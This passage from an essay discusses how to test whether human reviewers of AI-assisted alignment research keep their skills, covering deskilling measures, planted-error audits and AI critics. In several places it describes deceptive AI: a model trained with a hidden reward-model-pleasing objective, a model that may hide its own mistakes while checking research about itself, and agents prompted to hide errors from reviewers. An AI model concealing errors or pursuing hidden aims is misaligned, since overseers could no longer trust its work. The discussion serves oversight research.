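Trattner proposes two measures for experiments of this kind. One is the tool-removal cost, the difference between people's performance with and without the AI at one point in time. To measure it, the company randomly chooses which cases a reviewer gets AI help with. If reviewers judge 80% of cases correctly with help and 55% without it, the tool-removal cost is 25 percentage points.

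The epistemic transfer effect is the difference in later unaided accuracy between reviewers who practised with AI and those who practised without it. To measure it, the company randomly assigns reviewers to one kind of practice or the other. Some time later, everyone judges new cases without AI. If those who practised with AI get 55% right and those who practised alone get 65%, the transfer effect is −10 points.

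A 25-point drop in scores when the tools are removed doesn't show that anyone lost skill. The reviewers may have scored 55% alone before the company had any AI. If the company buys a better assistant and assisted performance rises from 80% to 90%, the drop grows to 35 points even though the reviewers still score 55% alone.

A negative transfer effect doesn't show it either, because it compares two groups with each other and not with their own earlier performance. All of these groups have a transfer effect of −10:

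| Unaided score before practice (both groups) | After practice with AI | After practice alone | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 65% | Both groups improved |
| 60% | 55% | 65% | Only the AI group got worse |
| 70% | 55% | 65% | Both groups got worse |

To show that people have lost skill, a company needs comparable unaided scores from before and after they began using AI. To attribute the loss to AI, it also needs a group that kept working without AI over the same period. Few companies would agree to keep such a group for a year, but they could introduce a new AI checker to some teams a few months before others, in random order, and compare the teams in the meantime. Gan and Gan propose a similar study.

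The order of the cases matters too. In the study of health claims, everyone who had practised with AI then judged four more claims with its help and four without. Among those who had seen the AI's answer first, accuracy fell from 88.6% with help to 69.2% without it. But the unaided claims always came last, so tiredness could explain part of the drop, and Trattner doesn't count the drop as an effect of removing the tool.

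### How many reviews a test needs

Suppose reviewers catch 70% of errors unaided at the first test. The company wants an 80% chance of noticing if this has fallen to 50%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of flawed reports it needs on each occasion:

(1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5))² ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

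The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%, and 0.6 is the average of the two catch rates. Smaller losses are much harder to detect:

| Catch rate falls from 70% to | Reviews of flawed reports needed on each occasion |
|---|---|
| 60% | 356 |
| 50% | 93 |
| 40% | 42 |
| 30% | 24 |

Five reviewers could do 93 reviews of flawed reports by taking about 19 each. But if each review takes four hours and the test includes as many sound reports as flawed ones, every reviewer spends almost four weeks on it. The company could shorten the cases to half an hour, for example by supplying one script and a page of results instead of a whole project. The test would then take each reviewer about two and a half days, but it would no longer cover the skill of deciding where in a large project to look.

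The 93 reviews also have to be independent, and reviews by the same person aren't quite, because a reviewer who has slept badly will do worse on every case that day. The usual correction multiplies the number of reviews needed by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number each person does and *r* is the correlation between one person's reviews. If *r* is only 0.05, ten reviewers need to read 17 flawed reports each, five need to read more than 250 each, and four could never read enough. Spreading the cases over several weeks would reduce the correlation, because one bad day would then affect fewer of them.

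Having all five people review the same 19 reports produces 95 reviews but doesn't solve the problem, because a few unusually hard reports would lower everyone's score at once.

A small team that gives each person four flawed reports has about a one in four chance of detecting a fall in its catch rate from 70% to 50%. Its managers might see no significant change and conclude that the reviewers have not got worse. They should report the range of losses that the result can't rule out, which would be very wide. Gan and Gan calculate that even 100 flawed and 100 sound reports give only a rough estimate when false alarms are taken into account. If a team catches half of the errors in such a test and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound reports, its true catch rate at that level of false alarms could be from about 31% to 69%.

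This also makes it hard to start retraining at the right time. Distinguishing a team that catches 60% of errors from one that catches 50% takes almost 400 flawed reports per test, so a small company can't rely on scores to detect a decline in time. It could instead require a minimum amount of practice regardless of scores, as the reactor rules do, and use the test to check for large losses. Several companies could also share cases and combine their results, which would show whether reviewers in general are getting worse, but not whether a particular team is.

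The numbers are even less informative about individuals. Someone who catches 70% of errors in the long run will catch five or fewer on a ten-error test about 15% of the time. A company that disciplined people for one bad test would punish a lot of good reviewers.

### What happened when regulators asked pilots to practise

Aviation has the longest experience of asking experts to practise without their tools. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) told airlines that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. EASA (2013), the European regulator, made a similar recommendation, though neither was mandatory.

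The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) recommends that every training course include a test of manual flying. It also advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand occasionally, and lets the captain decide when this is safe. It recommends against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them, and the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats this advice. A company that set a minimum number of unaided reviews would have the same problem, because nobody knows how many are enough.

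Some evidence suggests that practice helps. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand, and recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did. The study was observational, so pilots who were already good at manual flying may have chosen to do more of it.

There is much less evidence that the guidance has led to more practice. Three years after the first alert, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA hadn't checked whether pilots were flying by hand more often. Of the nine airlines auditors visited, two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. ICAO's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024) reports that pilots at a sample of three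 large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes of the total flight time on average. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid practising because they fear triggering alerts in the systems that monitor flight data.

Reviewers might have a similar reason to avoid unaided work if their managers count how many reports they finish. An employer who wants people to practise has to set aside time for it and accept slower output.

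The audit also shows why a test has to control which tools people use. A pilot who conducts evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a graded flight, to reduce the chance of an error. This may have been within the rules, which allowed various levels of automation, but it made the flight weak evidence of how well they could fly by hand.

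Self-assessment can't replace testing, because people can overestimate how much skill they have kept. Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. The pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but their average scores on the five manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, where 4 was the standard for their licence.

### Whether AI developers do this

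No AI developer seems to have published an account of testing its alignment researchers without AI, though one could be doing it privately. In its staff survey, Anthropic asked people about their skills but didn't test them.

The closest examples come from elsewhere. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes that surgeons maintain their ability to work without AI and have it assessed periodically, as airlines are supposed to do with manual flying. GPAI Policy Lab doesn't score anyone, but its policy lists warning signs for colleagues to watch for in each other. One is that people's written work stays as good or improves while they get worse at defending it in conversation. A small alignment team could easily check for this by having a colleague spend 15 minutes questioning a reviewer, without AI, after the reviewer approves a report. The colleague could ask why the comparison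 model was necessary or what else could explain the result. This wouldn't produce a reliable score, but it would expose a reviewer who had only agreed with the checker.

### If AI is always available, why test people without it?

The obvious objection to unassisted tests is that reviewers will never have to work without AI. Nobody tests accountants on long division, and Trattner accepts that a calculator can be useful without teaching anyone arithmetic. One Anthropic engineer compared using Claude to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. If reviewers always work with AI, it seems more sensible to test them with it.

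Gan and Gan's simulation partly supports the objection. They compare organisations with AI checkers of different quality, each of which chooses how much human skill it is worth paying to maintain:

| | Weakest checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors missed overall | 15.0% | 8.8% |

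The organisation with the best checker lets its people's skills fade because those skills add little while the checker works. It still misses fewer errors overall, even though its checker is unavailable about a fifth of the time. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that letting skills fade can be reasonable when a missed error does the same harm whenever it happens.

That assumption is doubtful for a safety assessment, because the available AI may itself be under suspicion. Suppose a company suspects that its newest model hides its mistakes, and that this model also checks the research on whether it does. The company can't rely on the model to answer that question, even if it is always available. Someone also has to become suspicious in the first place. A security engineer at Anthropic described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented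 junior engineer might propose, and recognising the danger took experience.

The company could turn to a different AI, such as an older model that it trusts more, which would help, although models from different companies also share many errors. If the company's fallback is a reviewer with an older model, the checkpoint should test reviewers with that model and remove only the AI that might be wrong. Gan and Gan add that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has another good way to check the work or can safely postpone the decision, as an AI company often can.

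Testing the reviewer and the AI together is still worthwhile, and it is more informative when the reviewer is also tested alone. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, people catch 50% of errors alone and 91% with an AI checker, with a 5% false alarm rate in both cases. On their assumptions, the checker alone would catch about 80%. If a company ran all three tests and found that people with the checker also caught only 80%, its reviewers would be adding nothing. They might be deferring to the checker, or finding only the errors it already finds. The company could then look at cases where a reviewer was right alone but wrong with help.

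Some research may become so difficult that unaided people do no better than chance. Repeated testing would then be pointless, but a single test would show that the company can't count on human review as a backup for that kind of work.

### Passing an easy test

Checkpoints could leave a company worse off if it trusts reviewers who aren't ready because they scored well. The FAA warns that many of the exercises pilots must fly by hand are familiar and repetitive, and may not measure their skill in anything else. The Inspector General's report cites a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced emergencies both in the predictable form airlines use for training and in a less predictable one. The study concluded that what pilots practise in training may not carry over well to real flights.

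Reviewers could learn a test in the same way. After the first checkpoint with a faulty scoring script, everyone will count blank replies. That habit is useful, but it will raise their scores even if they have become worse at noticing unfamiliar problems. The company should retire cases once people have discussed them, and include some that involve the odd behaviour of recent models.

Testing reviewers on easy cases can also hide a loss of skill. In the model of suspicion used earlier, flawed reports look more suspicious than sound ones on average, and the gap is larger for obvious errors. Suppose a reviewer loses a quarter of the ability to tell the two apart but still rejects 5% of sound reports. The catch rate falls from 99% to 91% on errors that started out 4 units more suspicious than sound reports, and from 64% to 44% on errors that started out 2 units more suspicious. A manager who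 saw only the 91% would probably be satisfied and miss the larger drop on subtler errors.

Even a well-designed test is limited to cases with known answers. It can include only mistakes that somebody has already found or planted, so it leaves out errors that everyone missed and questions that nobody can answer yet. A reviewer could find every faulty scoring script and still be no better than anyone else at judging whether a model that behaves honestly in tests will stay honest when it is much more capable.

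## Adversarial audits: planting errors to see who finds them

An adversarial audit measures how well review works under ordinary conditions. A separate team plants errors in real research, the usual human and AI reviewers check it, and the team counts how many of the planted errors the reviewers find. People who take an unassisted checkpoint know that it is a test. In their ordinary work they are busier, have an AI checker's report in front of them, and expect most of what they read to be sound.

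### Running an audit

Suppose a company picks three researchers who won't be reviewers. They copy 20 reports waiting for review, including the one on false claims of success, and plant one error in each copy. The reviewers receive these copies along with a larger number of untouched reports.

For every planted error, the team records in a register the original text or code, the altered version, why the change matters, and what a reviewer has to say to get credit for finding it. Someone outside both groups keeps the register sealed until the reviews are finished. Setting the standard in advance stops the team from deciding afterwards that a vague complaint counts as finding the error. The register also prevents anyone who slipped a real flaw into the research from passing it off as part of the audit.

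The review then goes ahead as usual, with the same AI checkers and no extra time. Afterwards the team opens the register and compares it with what the reviewers wrote. A reviewer who rejects a flawed report doesn't automatically get credit, because they may have rejected it for a bad reason. The team also reads every objection that doesn't match an entry in the register, since each one is either a false alarm or a real error.

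Finally, the team withdraws every altered copy and checks against the register that no planted error remains. Until then, nobody should base a decision on any of the 20 reports, and agents shouldn't build on them. In Anthropic's April experiment, for example, a planted error could have spread through the agents' shared forum before a person read it. The company also has to keep the results out of its agents' training data, because they show which errors reviewers miss.

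Reviewers should know that the company runs audits, or they will feel deceived when they find out. They shouldn't know when an audit is running or which reports it includes. Just knowing about the audits may change how they work, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If the company plants enough errors to raise the share of flawed reports from 1% to 10%, and reviewers know it, they should catch more of the genuine errors too. In the model of suspicion used earlier, the catch rate rises from 10% to 46%. This helps, but the audit score will then overstate the share of errors reviewers catch in periods without planted errors.

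### Choosing the errors

The score depends heavily on what the team plants. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The errors in the first version were so basic that the models found them too easily for the test to be useful. Litvak made later versions harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes, for example by removing the sentence that explained how a paper had calculated its main measure.

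In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors at three levels of severity, which shows where detection starts to fail. They also gave each AI reviewer an unaltered copy of every paper to see how often it raised false alarms. A company could use both methods.

In the deception project, the team could plant errors at several stages. These could include a definition of deception that covers honest mistakes, a comparison model that received less training, a script that counts blank replies as honest, or a conclusion about all deception drawn only from coding tasks. If the team planted errors only in scripts, reviewers who never question a conclusion could still get a perfect score.

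Some planted errors turn out to be harmless. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and made a small change to each, meant to stop the experiment from supporting its claim. People with graduate training in the field checked a sample, from which the researchers estimated that 86% of the 1,858 altered designs contained a real and consequential flaw. In most of the other cases, the checkers agreed that the method had changed but not that it had become clearly worse. At that rate, about three of the company's 20 planted errors would be harmless, and a perfect reviewer would score only 17. A second expert should therefore confirm each error before it goes into the register, which also excludes errors too fuzzy for two experts to agree on.

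### Estimating how many errors remain

An audit can also give a rough estimate of how many genuine errors the reviewers missed, a method that software engineers call error seeding. Suppose the reviewers find 12 of the 20 planted errors, which is 60%, and also find 9 genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers found 60% of those too. The reports then contained

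9 ÷ 0.6 = 15

genuine errors, and 6 remain. But genuine errors may be harder to find:

| How easy genuine errors are to find | Share of them found | Genuine errors in total | Still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| As easy as planted ones | 60% | 15 | 6 |
| Half as easy | 30% | 30 | 21 |
| A quarter as easy | 15% | 60 | 51 |

The audit doesn't show which row is right. The first row is probably too optimistic, because the genuine errors, unlike the planted ones, have already survived the agent's own checks.

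Twenty planted errors is also a small sample. Catching 12 of them gives a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78% for the true catch rate on errors like these. So even if the first row is right, between 3 and 14 errors could remain.

The estimate improves if the company handles each kind of error separately, as Litvak suggests for AI reviewers. Suppose ten of the planted errors were coding mistakes, of which the reviewers found nine, and ten were missing comparisons, of which they found three. If the reviewers also found nine genuine errors, six of them coding mistakes and three missing comparisons, the estimated total is 6 ÷ 0.9 + 3 ÷ 0.3, or about 17, which leaves about 8 unfound. If three were coding mistakes and six were missing comparisons, the estimated total would be about 23, with about 14 unfound. The method fails for any kind of error that reviewers never find, because it has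 no count to scale up.

Reviewers who find every planted error may still miss others. Reviewers who miss 10% of errors would find all 30 errors in a 30-error audit about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so a perfect score shows, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is no higher than about 10%. To lower that limit to 1%, they would have to find about 300 out of 300. If each planted error takes half a day to prepare, 300 of them would take one person 150 working days.

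### What people catch

Medical journals tested their reviewers by planting errors long before AI wrote any research. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the eight on average. One group received the paper in the normal way and didn't know about the study. Its results didn't differ significantly from those of the other groups, which is mildly reassuring for audits that reviewers know about. Asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference either.

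Schroter and colleagues got similar results in 2008. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about peer review, they put nine major and five minor errors into papers for the medical journal *BMJ*'s reviewers. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each of three papers, and on average they found 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors. All three papers reported previously published randomised trials, as *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* explains, so the original versions had already passed review.

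Individual reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the serious errors. Three reviewers who each found 30% independently would together find 66% (1 − 0.7³), but real reviewers would find fewer if they tend to miss the same difficult errors. Journal reviewers also usually work from the paper alone. A reviewer at an AI company can open the code and the raw transcripts, which should help, but may have many more reports to review.

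A more recent experiment did give people the code. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to check a published social science study with its original data and code. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT however they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead and couldn't read the paper, code or data themselves. The organisers included studies in which they had already found coding errors, without telling the teams, rather than planting new ones. They also asked the teams for robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a result depends on a particular choice.

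| | Without AI | With AI help | Led by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the chosen results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Teams with AI help found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference in minor errors could easily be. An organiser who checked only whether teams reproduced the results would have concluded that AI help did no harm.

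The gap may have arisen because the teams with ChatGPT searched less thoroughly themselves, although the experiment didn't test this. It probably doesn't come from weaker researchers or lost skill, because the assignment was random and lasted a single day.

The events took place between February and November 2024, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the results for AI-led teams are almost no guide to how current models would perform. The comparison between the first two columns may be more relevant today, since it partly concerns how people behave when they have help. But a current model would find many more of the errors that people relied on it to catch. Brodeur and colleagues also offered everyone co-authorship regardless of what they found, which may have reduced some teams' effort.

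In a Redwood Research benchmark of machine learning projects, people with AI help located the planted flaws about half the time.

### What to do with a low score

By these standards, 12 out of 20 is a good score, but it is still poor for reviewers whose approval could lead a company to deploy an unsafe model. The company should first worry about the reports these reviewers approved in recent months, which probably contain errors like the ones they missed. It can't repeat every review, but it can have someone else check the few results the safety assessment depends on, and postpone the decision until they finish.

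Next, the company should find out why the reviewers missed each of the eight errors. The records may show that nobody opened the faulty script. If somebody did, the company can show that reviewer the relevant 20 lines and ask whether anything is wrong. A reviewer who sees the error immediately probably needed more time or fewer reports to review, while one who still can't see it needs training. If the AI checker had approved the script, the company should also test whether people find such errors when they read the code before seeing the checker's verdict.

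Training helps, but the effect may not last. ASAPbio, a nonprofit that works on scientific publishing, summarises an earlier trial in which Schroter and colleagues (2004) trained journal reviewers. The trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, but six months later the benefit was no longer apparent. The trained reviewers also became more likely to recommend rejection, so part of the effect may have been that they were generally more critical. A company that relied on a course like this would have to repeat it at least twice a year and test whether repeating it works.

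A more durable remedy is to add an automatic check for the missed error. Once a program rejects any experiment with an unusual number of blank replies, nobody has to remember to look for them. The next audit should then use different errors.

### Whether AI critics can fill the gap

If people find only a quarter or a half of serious errors, a company could use AI models to look for the rest. OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a model it trained to criticise code, partly using bugs that people had planted. McAleese and colleagues reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that such critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, but did so less when working with a person.

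Finding an error in a whole research paper is harder. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used two AI models to insert errors into machine learning papers. Each of the 713 altered versions, some made from the same paper, contained an error that undermined one of the paper's main claims. Five leading models then tried to identify the passage containing the error. The best, GPT 5, succeeded in 39% of the versions when it could name ten passages, and in 9% when it could name only one.

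Xi and colleagues made FLAWS hard on purpose by discarding errors that looked too easy, and then any error that a model could find again after writing it. Of the 9,154 errors GPT 5 wrote, 468 passed all the filters. The 39% therefore understates the share of ordinary errors these models could find.

Newer tests have produced much higher scores. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. The best result came from OpenAIReview, a University of Chicago lab's program that has a language model read a paper one passage at a time. Zubeldia and colleagues tested 11 other systems alongside their own, Skepthical, which looks up cited papers and runs code to check numbers.

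| Test | Papers | Best single system | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Machine learning | GPT 5, ten guesses | 39% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 72% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | Skepthical | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81% |
| Litvak | Psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% |

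The later tests used different errors, so the rise from 39% doesn't measure only progress in AI. The 2026 scores are far higher than journal reviewers' scores, though the reviewers read different papers. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably find more errors.

The results depend heavily on how the critic is set up. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that two open-weight models found 12% of planted errors when asked for a normal review, and 22% when the request included one more sentence telling them to verify what they read. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test on astrophysics papers, the coding agent Claude Code found 29% of the errors with a one-sentence request and 61% with detailed instructions. It wrote programs to check the papers' numbers only when it had the detailed instructions. A company should therefore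 audit its own checker in the setup it actually uses, and not rely on a published score for the same model.

Critics also take up reviewers' time. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on ten papers and found 71 planted errors. That leaves roughly 44 other comments per paper, and at five minutes each, judging them would take a person more than three and a half hours per paper. Some of those comments must point to real faults in the original papers, but Litvak didn't check how many. Zubeldia and colleagues checked the comments on their unaltered copies, and for most systems fewer than 10% were clearly wrong. Comments about mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of these comments were wrong on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine learning papers.

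### What AI critics miss

Together, the AI systems in Litvak's test found 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they missed were all deletions. In one paper, for example, Litvak removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. A write-up of the deception project that leaves out a possible explanation for the result poses the same kind of problem, because a reviewer has to know what should be there to notice that it is missing.

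*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which agents reviewed 72 student research projects. The agents reliably caught technical, code and data problems, but missed problems of interpretation and context. This suggests that AI critics are strongest at checks with clear right answers, and that people still have to make the checks that require judgment.

Tampered ML tests how well models judge whether an experiment can support its claim. To learn whether AI can help automate alignment research, Ebadian and colleagues showed models pairs of experimental designs, one original and one altered, and asked which was sounder. Claude Opus 5 chose the original whichever design came first in 78% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

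But a reviewer normally sees only one version. When Opus 5 scored each design separately, the original received the higher score in 69% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that could identify the original in 38% of pairs and guessed on the rest would do equally well. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, since about one in seven of the altered designs may have no real flaw. Ebadian and colleagues had also removed many pairs that models found easy.

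The models sometimes preferred a flawed design because it was more specific or followed common practice. On a harder set of pairs, two models did much better when the researchers told them one design had a flaw and what kind. An experienced reviewer can give an AI critic similar help. "Check how the script treats empty replies" is a better instruction than "find any errors", but only someone who already suspects the script would think to give it.

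### When the checker shares the author's blind spots

In Anthropic's August experiment, copies of the same model did the research and checked it. An ordinary audit can make this kind of arrangement look much safer than it is, because an agent asked to plant an error will plant one it can recognise. The agent makes accidental mistakes without recognising them, and a checker built on the same model may miss them too.

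Suppose the checker finds 18 of 20 planted errors, or 90%, but only 30% of the errors that its own model makes by accident. If it finds 9 accidental errors, the company will calculate from the 90% rate that there were 10 and one remains, when there were actually 30 and 21 remain.

Using several different models helps, but less than it might seem, because they miss some of the same errors. Nguyen and colleagues' six models together found 83% of the planted errors, compared with 72% for the best one. If the misses of the 11 systems Litvak tested were unrelated, their catch rates imply that all 11 would miss about 1 error in 6,500. The actual figure was 7 in 100. Some overlap was inevitable, because several of the 11 were versions of the same model. But models from different families share errors too, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found.

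FLAWS also gives little support to the idea that a second company's model will find what the first one missed. Models from other companies found between 14% and 28% of the errors that GPT 5 had written and then failed to find, while GPT 5 itself found 31% of them on a further attempt. This doesn't prove that the models share blind spots, because GPT 5 was the strongest of the five.

A company can reduce the problem by having people choose the planted errors. Better still, it can use real mistakes by its agents that somebody found without the checker, for example when a replication failed. An audit most needs to include these errors, so the company should keep a list of them. But only people who can verify research without the checker can add to that list.

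### Testing alignment researchers

In 2025 Anthropic ran an "auditing game" in which researchers looked for a fault planted in a model (Marks et al., *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Anthropic trained the model to pursue a hidden aim of doing whatever it believed the system scoring its answers would reward, even where that system was known to be wrong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three discovered it. The fourth team, which did not, could talk to the model but couldn't study its internal activity or training data.

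This is good evidence that skilled researchers can find a planted fault when they have the right access. But with only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The teams also had no other work and knew they were looking for something. A reviewer with 30 ordinary reports to read has much less reason to suspect any one of them.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a test that would come closer to reviewing research. One team would prompt an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to catch them with help from other agents. The researchers would record which kinds of error escaped, how serious they were, and which ways of reviewing worked best. Because the test covers a whole collection, the hidden errors could include a doubtful assumption that ten papers share, which an audit of separate reports might miss. The test's weakness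 is that errors hidden on purpose may look quite different from the ones that mainly worry Bowkis and colleagues, which are mistakes the agents don't notice themselves.

*Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post about its author's own paper, proposes giving AI safety researchers faulty outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them, to see whether they notice. If they miss fairly simple flaws, they are unlikely to find complicated ones. But finding the simple flaws wouldn't show that they could find complicated ones, so a good result would be much less informative than a bad one. The author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, but that a similar approach might be worth testing, and cites the auditing game as the most similar attempt so far.

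A small version looks feasible. If 30 alignment researchers each reviewed three flawed reports, mixed with sound ones, the 90 reviews would measure their average catch rate to within about 10 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if each person's reviews tend to be similar. That is enough to tell a group that catches 30% of such errors, like the journal reviewers, from one that catches 60%. The post also suggests skipping the experiment and working on remedies as if the researchers had done badly. That would save time, but the people designing the remedies wouldn't know which errors they most needed to catch.
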